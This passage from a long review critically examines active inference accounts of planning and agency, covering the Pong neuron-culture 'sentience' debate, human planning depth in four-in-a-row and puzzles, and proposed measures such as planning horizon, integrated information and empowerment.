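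2. They translated the network into a generative model. Neural activity stood for beliefs about the sources, connection strengths for beliefs about how the sources were mixed, and firing thresholds for the prior probability that a source was on.
3. They calculated how the connections would change if they followed the slope of free energy downwards, using no further recordings.
4. They compared the result with the remaining 90 sessions.

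Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%. Isomura and colleagues also report that they could predict more than 80% of the neurons' responses in the last session.

The drug bicuculline made the neurons more excitable and diazepam made them less so, and both interfered with learning. The model behaved similarly when the researchers set its prior probability that a source was on to 80% or 20%, instead of the correct 50%.

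The prediction of the responses is stronger evidence than the 4% figure. The researchers estimated the connections by fitting the same network model to the recordings, so the 4% figure compares the model's predictions with estimates that already assume the model.

The network's cost function is also mathematically equivalent to free energy, so one could derive the same predictions from the network's learning rule without mentioning beliefs. The experiment supports that learning rule, and the Bayesian account is an interpretation of it. The main results do not include a comparison with the predictions of a rival learning rule.

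None of this tests planning. The neurons could not influence the stimulation, and the generative model had no transitions between hidden states, so it could not represent what would happen next.

### The dispute over "sentience"

Critics objected more to the Pong paper's title than to its measurements. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) challenged the claim that a single layer of neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior". Its 30 signatories defended scientists' negative reaction as legitimate. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, had been more favourable in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022). She called the work robust and interesting but unsurprising, and described what the neurons did as simple circuit responses.

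Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in the same journal with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They said they had used "sentience" in a modest, technical sense, as the field does with "surprise" and "belief". They denied seeking publicity and pointed out that the published paper had defined the term. They accepted that they had left out some earlier work, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

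The Pong paper uses a modest definition of sentience, under which a system is sentient if it is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. *E. coli* meets this definition because it adjusts the sensitivity of its receptors. A reader who saw only the title would not expect "sentience" to cover bacteria, so the critics had good reason to object to the word.

The reply also doesn't cover all of the team's claims. The Pong paper says elsewhere that sentient behaviour requires a system to infer how its actions will influence its environment. In 2023, Friston and colleagues, including Kagan, wrote that the cultures counted as sentient because one could describe them as planning with a model of the consequences of their actions. This is a much stronger claim than saying the cultures are responsive, and it needs separate evidence.

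### Whether the cultures planned

The main argument that the neurons plan is that a simulated agent that scored its next move by expected free energy also learned to play Pong, so planning could explain the rallies. Friston and colleagues add that reinforcement learning cannot explain them, because nobody knows what a culture of neurons finds rewarding, whereas the free energy principle identifies what it should avoid. That helps explain why the experimenters used noise as feedback, but not how the neurons used it.

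The Pong paper itself suggests a mechanism that involves no planning. Predictable stimulation may stabilize the connections between neurons, while unpredictable stimulation disrupts them. Connections that produce hits would then tend to last, and those that produce misses would keep changing.

Suppose a culture can have either of two patterns of connections. With the good pattern it misses 10% of balls, and with the bad one it misses 50%. After each miss, the noise has a one-in-five chance of disrupting the connections, and either pattern is then equally likely to form. The good pattern lasts for 50 balls on average and the bad one for 10, so in the long run the culture has the good pattern 83% of the time. Its hit rate rises from 70%, when both patterns are equally common, to 83%. The culture improves even though nothing in it predicts where the ball will go or what a movement of the paddle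 would do.

According to the caption to a video of the game, after a hit the paddle often moves to where the ball will return, before the ball has reached the opposite wall. If careful measurement confirmed this, it would suggest that the neurons had learned something about the ball's path. It would not be evidence of planning, because the reactive baseline agent in *JAXbounce* also predicted where the ball would land.

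A better test would change what the culture knows about consequences without letting it act:

1. While the culture controls the paddle, every upward movement produces one harmless pattern of pulses and every downward movement another.
2. The experimenters disconnect the paddle and repeatedly follow the "up" pattern with noise.
3. They reconnect the paddle and record the culture's first movements, before it receives any new feedback.

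A planner would combine what it had learned in the first two steps and avoid moving up. A culture that only keeps or loses connections after its own hits and misses would not be expected to avoid that movement. Even a positive result would need checking, because the "up" pattern might reactivate the neurons that move the paddle up, and the noise could then weaken their connections directly. All three steps would have to fit into one session, since the cultures seemed to forget between sessions and did not tolerate tests longer than an hour and a half.

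The Pong researchers also propose testing the cultures with a delay between neural activity and its effect on the game, and with stimulation that does not depend on the game. These tests would show how much the cultures need to control what happens to them. They would not by themselves distinguish planning from a learned reaction, because a learned reaction can also depend on control and can adapt to a fixed delay.

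### Estimating how far ahead people look

The claim that people plan is less controversial, so researchers can ask how far ahead they look. One approach is to build a model player that searches through possible moves, then adjust the length of its search until its choices resemble a person's.

Van Opheusden and colleagues did this in a 2023 paper in *Nature* with a version of four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), which used the same game with patients.

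*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) describes a closely related version of the model. It works as follows:

1. The model gives each possible move a value, based on the position that the move leads to.
2. It selects a promising position and considers every legal move from there.
3. It uses the values of these new positions to revise the values of the moves that led to them.
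4. It repeats the last two steps until it stops searching, then chooses a move.

A "stopping parameter" controls how long the search continues. Suppose one move makes three in a row immediately, while another looks weaker but forces a win a few turns later. A short search favours the first move because it ends before reaching the win that a longer search would find. Researchers estimate the parameter by finding the value that makes the person's actual moves most probable across many such choices.

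For people who had played for hours, the average was 636 expansions of the search tree, or a depth of about five moves. From an empty board there are about 45 million possible sequences of five moves, so a player can look that far only by ignoring most of them. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that estimated depth increased with expertise. The work on new games compares this expert model with an "Intuitive Gamer" that searches less deeply and evaluates positions more simply. It concludes that people reason about unfamiliar games with what its title calls "fast and flat simulation".

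These depths are estimates inferred from players' moves. A player who recognizes a winning pattern at a glance may choose the same move as one who works through five turns to find it. If the model evaluates positions less accurately than the player does, matching the player's moves may require a deeper search, which would make the estimate too high.

People do not always choose the same move in the same position, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) estimates this limit by training neural networks on a very large set of human moves, which provides a way to check the search model. The paper reports that the search model already describes human choices well, in the laboratory and online, but can be refined further. If the networks predicted moves much better than the search model, that would mean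 the search model misses regularities in people's moves. Even a small gap would not prove that people search as the model does, since another process could produce the same moves.

### Looking only as far as the problem requires

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) used gem-collecting puzzles whose minimum required planning depth ranged from one to eight steps. The researchers compared people's first plans, meaning the gems they collected before first backtracking, with the choices of eight model planners, one for each depth. For each minimum depth, the planner with that depth was most often the best fit.

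People might plan only as far as a puzzle requires without knowing in advance how hard it is. They could look one step ahead, then two, and so on, stopping as soon as they find a solution. A shallow plan on an easy puzzle is therefore weak evidence about how far someone can plan.

None of these models relies on active inference. Four-in-a-row players can see the whole board, and the search model chooses moves based on their prospects of winning. Evidence that people look ahead supports the general idea that they plan, whichever score they use to compare their options.

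### Testing active inference against people's choices

A test of active inference in particular has to compare how well its score and a rival score predict the same choices. In the one-step maze, for example, an agent that uses expected free energy goes to the cue first 41% of the time, while one that considers only its preferences does so a third of the time. If a person goes to the cue on 82 of 200 first moves, those choices are about 13 times as probable under expected free energy as under preferences alone, so 200 trials provide only moderate evidence.

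A third model, in which the person has a habit of going to the cue 41% of the time, would fit equally well. To rule it out, the researchers could look at what the person does after reading the cue. The habit model predicts another visit 41% of the time, while the expected free energy model predicts 16%.

The person might also consult the cue only because it helps them find food, as a reward-maximizing planner would. The sign that shows the colour of the experimenter's coat would distinguish these explanations. If people kept visiting the sign while they were uncertain about the coat and stopped once they knew its colour, a term for information gain would improve the model's fit. If they ignored the sign, reward and planning ahead would be enough to explain their behaviour.

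### Comparing a planning model with the rodent brain

*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) compares an active inference agent with findings from rodents. In the rodent task, devised by El-Gaby and colleagues, an animal collects rewards by visiting four places in a repeating order, A, B, C and D. The places change between blocks of trials, but the order stays the same. An animal that has learned this will head quickly back to A after discovering D in a new layout.

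The agent learns the cycle separately from the places. Its upper level represents the order of the four goals. A mapping, which the agent can relearn quickly, links each goal to a location. The lower level uses inductive planning to reach the current goal. The researchers trained the lower level on the maze in advance, because the rodents also knew the maze before they learned the task.

The agent adapted to new layouts better than one that learned each layout as a separate cycle and one that chose its goals at random. All the agents used the same lower level to navigate, so the comparison shows the benefit of learning the general structure of a task. It does not test whether planning by expected free energy explains the animals' behaviour better than another kind of planning.

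Van de Maele and colleagues also found that some units inside the agent responded to how far it had progressed towards a goal, regardless of which task it was doing. Others responded to combinations of goal and place, and units at the lower level responded to particular places. El-Gaby and colleagues had reported similar responses in neurons in the rodents' medial frontal cortex.

The researchers call this match qualitative. The model has the kinds of response found in the animals, but this does not show how much of the recorded activity it can explain. A reinforcement learner with the same two levels might develop similar units, because it would also need to track its goal, progress and location. To support active inference over reinforcement learning, a study would have to fit both models to the same recordings and show that expected free energy predicts activity that the reinforcement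 learner's values do not.

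## Proposed measures of planning depth and agency

The simulated agents and the human players differ in how far they look ahead, so a measure of planning depth would make them easier to compare. But depth has several meanings in active inference, and an agent can be deep in one sense and shallow in another. Priorelli and Stoianov (2025), in *Deep Hybrid Models*, follow earlier work by Friston and others in separating three. They simulate an arm that picks up a moving tool and then touches a moving ball with it, which shows all three:

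| Kind of depth | What it counts | In the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Steps into the future | First reach the tool, then reach the ball |
| Hierarchical | Levels, with slower states above faster ones | From the shoulder down to the hand and the tip of the tool |
| Factorial | Separate causes that combine to produce observations | The arm, the tool and the ball |

Priorelli and Stoianov also use "temporal depth" for the derivatives that an agent tracks in a continuous model, such as position, velocity and acceleration. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate of where a moving object is heading, but it involves no planning. The 2009 mountain car had this kind of depth, although it never compared two courses of action.

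Hierarchical depth can let an agent plan further ahead. *Deep temporal models and active inference* (Friston, Rosch and colleagues, 2017) describes a hierarchy in which each step at an upper level lasts for a whole sequence of steps at the level below. If each upper step spans six lower ones, a plan of four upper steps covers 24 lower ones. But a hierarchy need not contain any plans. A program that transcribes speech may have levels for sounds, words and sentences without ever choosing an action.

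Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *'Seeing the Dark'*, make the same distinction. They define temporal thickness as how far into the future and the past an agent can project its own course of action and the consequences. Temporal stability, by contrast, increases towards the top of a perceptual hierarchy because the states there change slowly. A reader's belief that she is reading a detective story may be stable for hours, but it does not represent the consequences of anything she might do. Limanowski and Friston link the degree of consciousness to thickness, not to the depth of perception.

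### Candidates for a measure of planning depth

The simplest candidate measure is the planning horizon, the number of steps in each policy, which anyone with the program can look up. But a step can have any duration. A horizon of 100 steps in *JAXbounce* covered 1.7 seconds, while the doctor's horizon of two steps covered two days.

A second candidate is the number of policies the agent compares. With three actions and five steps, there are 3⁵ = 243 sequences. An agent that chooses once among 243 actions also compares 243 policies, so this number reflects both how far ahead the agent looks and how many options it has. It also depends on which sequences the designer leaves out. The player in the waiting game, for example, compared only 16 policies over 16 steps.

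The number of policies an agent evaluates can change from one moment to the next. In *The emergence of subjective temporality*, Bellingrath (2024) simulates an agent that tries to stay focused on a task and can either keep its state of attention or switch it. At each step, the agent evaluates at most one of these two policies. Once it finds one that is good enough, it follows that policy for the next two steps without evaluating either.

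Temporal thickness has so far been defined only in words. Computing it would require measuring how far it reaches into the future and into the past. The future reach could be the planning horizon, and the past reach could be the number of past steps about which a new observation still changes the agent's beliefs. If Wednesday's test result leads a doctor to revise an opinion about a patient's condition on Monday, the past reach is at least two days. The definition does not specify whether to add these two numbers or report them separately.

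Bellingrath does give a formula for something that sounds similar, the "width" of the subjective present:

width = KL[ q(o | π) ‖ p_C(o) ]

This is the risk term of expected free energy. Bellingrath proposes that it is the felt length of the present moment, and that this is why moments can seem long or short. The formula does not measure how many steps ahead an agent looks. In the maze with 90% reliable arms, the agent that has just read "left" at the cue has a width of 0.329 nats for the left arm and 3.529 nats for the right, although it looks exactly one step ahead in both cases.

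Authors use the term "counterfactual depth" in more than one way. Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference I*, describe it as the length of time and the number of possible trajectories that an agent can consider. They argue for a quantum theory of consciousness and treat agents with this kind of depth as conscious, but one can use the two measures without accepting either claim. Limanowski and Friston write instead that temporal thickness determines how rich an agent's counterfactual expectations are. That seems too strong, because an agent that compares two plans over 100 steps has a thicker model than one that compares 50 plans over one step, but it considers fewer alternatives.

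Wiest and Puniani's description of counterfactual depth covers both agents but does not rank them, because it has no rule for combining duration with the number of trajectories. It is also unclear what counts as one trajectory. If an agent has three actions and two observations can follow each, then over five steps there are 3⁵ = 243 sequences of actions but 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences of actions and observations.

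Recursion depth would measure an aspect of sophisticated inference that the horizon does not. One can define it as the largest number of future belief updates that the agent plans from. If the agent searches the whole tree, the recursion depth is one less than the horizon. If the agent abandons unlikely branches, it may look five steps ahead after one observation and two after another, so the average depth would differ from the maximum.

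The last candidate measure is the reach of backward induction, the number of moves back from the intended state that the calculation covers. The program repeats the same operation once for each move, so the reach is easy to count. For the Tower of Hanoi agent it was up to 64 moves, although the agent's planning horizon was one step. But 64 moves of backward induction are not equivalent to 64 steps of ordinary planning, because the calculation leaves out how likely each outcome is and what the agent would learn from it.

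Four of these candidates are formal quantities. Their values for some of the agents in earlier examples are:

| Agent | Planning horizon | Plans compared | Recursion depth | Backward reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze agent, one step | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze agent, two steps, fixed plans | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze agent, two steps, contingent plans | 2 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
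| Tower of Hanoi agent with an intended state | 1 | About 5 | 0 | Up to 64 |

The contingent maze agent has 27 plans because each plan specifies a first action and a response to each of two possible observations, with three options for each (3 × 3 × 3). The agent can find the best plan without listing them all. The five agents' order of depth depends on which column is used. The Tower of Hanoi agent ranks below the two-step maze agents by horizon but far above them by backward reach.

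### Depth estimated from behaviour

All four numbers come from the agent's program. When researchers can't read the program, as with people, they have to fit a model to the agent's choices. Using this method, they estimated a planning depth of about five moves for experienced four-in-a-row players. Such an estimate may differ from the horizon of the process that produced the choices.

The Tower of Hanoi agent scored only one move at a time, but a researcher who knew only its moves on the longer problems and fitted a forward-search model to them would probably conclude that it looked about eight steps ahead.

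The agent's designers could also have run the backward calculation in advance and stored the best move for each of the 360 arrangements. The agent would then play the same moves by looking them up, and all four of its depths would be 0 when it acted. Setting a new target would distinguish this agent from one that plans as it acts, so a behavioural estimate of depth is more informative when the goal changes during the test.

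### Information that an agent believes it shares with its actions

Other proposals measure agency without counting steps. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's formula for the strength of the sense of agency is

KL[ Q(μ, a) ‖ Q(μ) Q(a) ]

Here μ stands for the agent's lower-level internal paths, a for its actions, and Q for what the higher level believes about them. The formula gives the mutual information between μ and a, which is how much knowing one would reduce uncertainty about the other. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa present it as a counterpart of empowerment for systems that have beliefs about their own beliefs.

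Suppose a person thinks she is equally likely to intend to move her hand left or right, and that her hand follows her intention nine times in ten. Her score is 0.531 bits. It would be 1 bit if she thought her hand always followed her intention, and 0 if she thought it moved at random.

If she is instead 99% sure that she intends to move left, and still thinks that the hand always moves as she intends, her score drops to 0.081 bits. With complete certainty it would be 0, because two things can share information only if both are uncertain. As written, the formula therefore assigns no sense of agency to someone who knows exactly what she intends. Averaging over many occasions on which she intends different things would avoid this result.

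Sandved-Smith and Da Costa predict that the quantity will correlate with people's behaviour in an experiment where they have to work out which square they control. This experiment would test the feeling of control, not planning.

The formula applies only to systems with a higher level that has beliefs about a lower one, and neither the thermostat nor the maze agent has such a level. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call this nesting parametric depth. They expect the number of levels to stay finite, because each extra level has to improve prediction enough to justify the complexity it adds to the model. Parametric depth is separate from the three kinds of depth that Priorelli and Stoianov list.

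An observer could apply the same formula to simpler systems by using the true probabilities in place of the system's beliefs. The thermostat that heats on 30% of nights would then score 0.881 bits, because its internal state completely determines whether the heating is on. So this version does not distinguish reacting from planning either.

### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and his co-workers developed, aims to measure how conscious a system is. It compares the whole system with a version cut into parts that no longer influence each other. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, applied four such measures to active inference agents. The simplest is

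Φ_T = Σ I( next state of node i ; present states of the other nodes | present state of node i, action )

The sum runs over the nodes that make up the agent's internal state. Each term is the information that the other nodes provide about a node's next state, beyond what its own present state and the action provide. For example, the internal state might consist of two switches whose present positions are independent and equally likely to be on or off. If each switch always copies the other's position, each term is 1 bit and Φ_T is 2 bits, whereas Φ_T is 0 if each switch keeps its own position.

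Langer and colleagues simulated round agents that had to move along a track without touching its walls. Each agent had two binary sensors, four possible movements, and a model with two, three or four binary nodes. The researchers ran 1,000 agents of each size for 50,000 steps. They had first tried letting the agents learn every part of the model at once, but these agents mostly ended up repeating one turn, with internal states unrelated to their observations. The researchers therefore supplied the relation between states and observations.

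Agents with lower free energy tended to have higher integrated information, and the correlation grew stronger as the model grew larger. With four nodes, it was strong for Φ_T but weaker for the measures from later versions of the theory. Those measures add further requirements and take so much computation that the researchers could not test models much larger than four nodes. Langer and colleagues conclude that minimizing free energy seems to be related to integrating information, but not necessarily to the amount of consciousness as the theory defines it.

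Free energy poorly predicted how well the agents did their task. Its correlation with success in avoiding walls ranged from −0.11 to 0.02, depending on the size of the model and the type of correlation. Even without the agents that were almost always stuck, the correlation was never stronger than −0.33. A few agents had very low free energy and a success rate near 0, presumably because the sensor readings of an agent stuck against a wall are easy to predict.

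All of these agents chose their actions by expected free energy, so the experiment does not compare planners with reactive agents. The two switches score 2 bits without predicting anything, which suggests that Φ_T would not reliably distinguish the two kinds of agent. A planner whose hidden states each develop independently of the others would have a Φ_T of 0, however many steps it looked ahead.

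### Distance from an "ideal" agent

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes measuring agency by how close a system's objective is to an ideal one. The measure is meant to detect mesa-optimizers, parts of a trained AI system that pursue their own objectives. The ideal objective is a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and a term for whatever other goals the system has. The method expresses both objectives as reward functions, puts these into a standard form and measures the distance between them.

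Several of the formulas need correcting:

- The curiosity term carries the label of a KL divergence, but the formula is for cross-entropy. The two are equal only when the outcome is certain. For a fair coin that the agent predicts correctly, the divergence is 0 and the cross-entropy is 0.693 nats.
- The system is supposed to minimize the sum, which includes empowerment. With a positive weight, it would try to have as little control as possible.
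- Kapelko argues that the objective is smooth, but only asserts that it is convex, and then relies on this to predict how quickly agency emerges in training.
- The distance is supposed to be 0 only for identical functions. But the standard form removes differences of scale, so a reward function and its double are at distance 0. This is sensible, since doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best, but it contradicts the stated condition.

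Kapelko reports no experiment that tests the measure. Even with corrected formulas, the measure would describe what a system aims at and not how it chooses actions, so a table of learned action values and a planner with the same reward function would be at the same distance from the ideal.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it will observe. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, among them Polani and Friston, propose it as a measure of agency. The formula is

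empowerment = max I(A ; O) = max Σ p(a) p(o | a) log₂ [ p(o | a) / p(o) ]

where a is an action, o is the next observation, and the maximum is over all the ways of distributing probability among the actions. Engineers call this quantity the capacity of a channel. The agent's action plays the part of the message sent, and the observation that of the message received.

If turning a heater on always leads to a warm reading and turning it off always leads to a cold one, the choice can carry one bit of information, so empowerment is 1 bit. If each setting leads to the expected reading only nine times in ten, empowerment is 0.531 bits. If the heater is broken and the setting has no effect on the reading, empowerment is 0.

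Wilson and colleagues calculated empowerment with a horizon of one step, in a maze much like the one in earlier examples. One arm holds cheese, the other gives a shock, and a cue shows which arm has the cheese. The arms are completely reliable, but once the agent enters one, it can't leave and gets the same observation whatever it does.

| Situation | Go left | Go right | Go to the cue | Empowerment |
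|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Cheese or shock, 50/50 | Cheese or shock, 50/50 | "Left" or "right", 50/50 | 1 bit |
| In an arm, after finding cheese | Cheese | Cheese | Cheese | 0 |
| At the cue, after reading "right" | Shock | Cheese | "Right" | 1.585 bits |

At the start, going left and going right lead to the same mixture of observations, so the agent can distinguish only two actions by their results. This gives a maximum of log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and the agent would have to go to the cue half the time to reach it. If it chose each of the three actions equally often, the mutual information between its actions and observations would be only 0.918 bits. In the arm, all actions have the same result, so the maximum is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. After the cue, all three have different results, so the maximum is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

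Empowerment after reading the cue would be lower if the arms were less reliable. In the earlier maze, where the food arm gives food nine times in ten, it is 1.290 bits, because food and shocks no longer show for certain which arm the agent entered. Empowerment at the start is still 1 bit.

### Whether knowledge increases empowerment

Wilson and colleagues' main hypothesis is that exploring increases empowerment, because an agent that understands its surroundings better can control them better. They add that the reverse also holds, since an agent with no control cannot gather information. In their maze, the cue is the only place that provides an information gain (1 bit) and the only place where empowerment rises. They conclude that an agent does not need a separate goal of maximizing empowerment, because minimizing free energy already has this effect.

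The result depends on the definition of the hidden states. The model represents both arms by a single hidden state that produces cheese or a shock at random, so visiting an arm provides no information about hidden states. But an agent that goes left and finds cheese has learned where the cheese is. If the hidden state were the location of the cheese, an arm and the cue would each have an information gain of 1 bit. Visiting the arm would then remove all uncertainty and reduce empowerment to 0.

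Knowledge increases empowerment only if the agent can still act on it. The cue and the arms provide the same information, but the cue leaves all the agent's options available, while an arm removes them. In this simulation, exploring and gaining control go together, but with a small change to the model they do not.

### One agent with three scores

Wilson and colleagues describe their method as phenotyping, a term from computational psychiatry, where researchers look for the model settings that reproduce a patient's behaviour. They call a score of 0 bits low or zero agency, 1 bit intermediate agency and 1.585 bits high agency. But all three scores belong to the same agent, with the same preferences and way of choosing, and they differ because of where it is and what it has observed.

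A phenotype ought to stay with an agent when its circumstances change, but empowerment does not. A prisoner locked in a cell has less control over what she will observe than she had the day before, so her empowerment is lower. She has not become a worse planner, and she may be planning her escape. Empowerment therefore describes her situation, and measuring her ability would at least require comparing her with other people in the same cell.

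This also affects Wilson and colleagues' advice on governing AI. They suggest that only physical constraints work on zero-agency systems, that intermediate-agency systems also respond to direct external controls and to the shaping of their preferences, and that high-agency systems need social or normative influence on their internal models. By these scores, the maze agent would move from the intermediate group to the high-agency group when it reads the cue, and then to the zero-agency group when it enters an arm. A regulator would need a score that does not change from one step to the next.

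The score also does not reflect the definition of agency at the start of their paper. Drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson, they require that an agent act on its own beliefs and desires, that its actions follow rationally from its model of the world, and that an observer can explain those actions by these internal states. A remote-controlled toy in the maze with the same three movements and the same sensor would meet none of these conditions, yet it would have as much control over its observations as the planner.

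### What the agent could do and what it will do

Wilson and colleagues distinguish several versions of empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the true probabilities of observations given actions, while subjective empowerment uses the agent's own beliefs about those probabilities. An agent that wrongly believes a lever works has subjective empowerment but no objective empowerment. Wilson and colleagues gave the agent in their maze correct beliefs, so the two measures are equal there.

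They also distinguish potential empowerment, which assumes that the agent is free to choose any action, from actual empowerment, which takes account of what its preferences allow. In an example from Polani, a footballer with the ball can usually send it in many directions, but in front of an open goal the wish to score leaves only one.

If the agent always takes the same action in a given situation, the action cannot carry any information, so actual empowerment is 0. Wilson and colleagues accept that an agent that loves cheese would always score 0 on this measure, since it will certainly go to the cue and then to the cheese. They use potential empowerment instead.

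An agent that chooses by softmax falls in between. At the start of the earlier maze, it goes to the cue 41% of the time at a precision of 1, and its actions and observations share 0.976 bits of information. At a precision of 8, it goes to the cue 87% of the time, and they share 0.556 bits. The agent therefore scores lower when it pursues what it values more decisively. Potential empowerment avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's choices, but for the same reason it can't be used to study how the agent makes them.

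### How the coding of observations changes the score

The score also depends on what counts as a different observation. In pymdp, a software library for active inference, the maze agent separately observes its position (four options), its reward (three) and the cue's message (two), which makes 24 possible observations. The position alone shows which action the agent took, so empowerment is at its maximum from the first step, and visiting the cue cannot raise it. Wilson and colleagues built their simpler maze partly for this reason.

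With the broken heater, empowerment is 0 if the agent observes only the temperature. Adding a light that shows whether the switch is on raises empowerment to 1 bit, although the room stays just as cold.

Wilson and colleagues propose counting only the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about, which in the pymdp maze means only the reward. With the same three actions, empowerment would again be 1 bit at the start and 1.585 bits after the cue. They suggest that information gain could be restricted in the same way, so that the agent is curious only about observations it has preferences about. At a horizon of one step, however, this would remove the agent's reason to visit the cue, because the reward there is always "none" and the cue's useful message would no longer count.

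Empowerment can also cover several steps if a sequence of n actions is treated as the message sent and the final observation as the message received. With three actions and five steps, the maximum is log₂ 243, or 7.925 bits. Whoever does the measuring chooses n, which is not the agent's planning horizon. Empowerment over fixed sequences also leaves out the value of the cue, just as fixed plans do. From the start of Wilson and colleagues' maze, two-step empowerment is still 1 bit, because a sequence such as "cue, then left" ends in cheese or a shock with equal probability.

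### The measures compared

A useful test of these measures is whether they can distinguish three agents with the same body and surroundings. The first is reactive, the second scores its next move by expected free energy, and the third also uses backward induction from an intended state. No single measure distinguishes all three, but planning horizon and backward reach do so together. Both are 0 for the reactive agent. The other two agents have a planning horizon of 1, but the second has a backward reach of 0 and the third has a larger one. Measuring either quantity requires access to the agent's program, or at least a way to infer how it works. Objective empowerment is the easiest to measure from outside, but it is the same for all three agents.

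| Measure | What it needs | Usable if the system's model is unknown? | Does it separate the three agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | The length of the policies | Only as an estimate from behaviour | Separates the reactive agent from the planners |
| Number of policies compared | The list of policies that the agent scores | No | Separates the reactive agent from the planners |
| Temporal thickness | An agreed formula, and the reach into future and past | No | Depends on whether backward induction counts as reach |
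| Counterfactual depth | An agreed formula, a time span and a number of trajectories | No | Depends on what counts as a trajectory |
| Recursion depth | The structure of the search | No | No, it is 0 for all three |
| Reach of backward induction | The intended state and the number of moves traced back | No | Separates the third agent from the other two |
| Width of the present (Bellingrath) | Predicted and preferred outcomes | No | No, it does not count steps |
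| Mutual information between internal paths and actions | The agent's beliefs about its own internal states | No | No, and it is undefined without such beliefs |
| Integrated information | How the internal nodes influence each other | Yes, if one can record and vary the nodes | No, a reactive system can score higher than a planner |
| Distance from an ideal objective (Kapelko) | A reward function for the system and one for the ideal | Only after inferring a reward function | No, it ignores how the system chooses |
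| Objective potential empowerment | The true probability of each observation after each action | Yes, if one can vary the actions | No, it is the same for all three |
| Subjective potential empowerment | The agent's own predictions for each action | No | Defined only for the planners, and equal if their predictions are |
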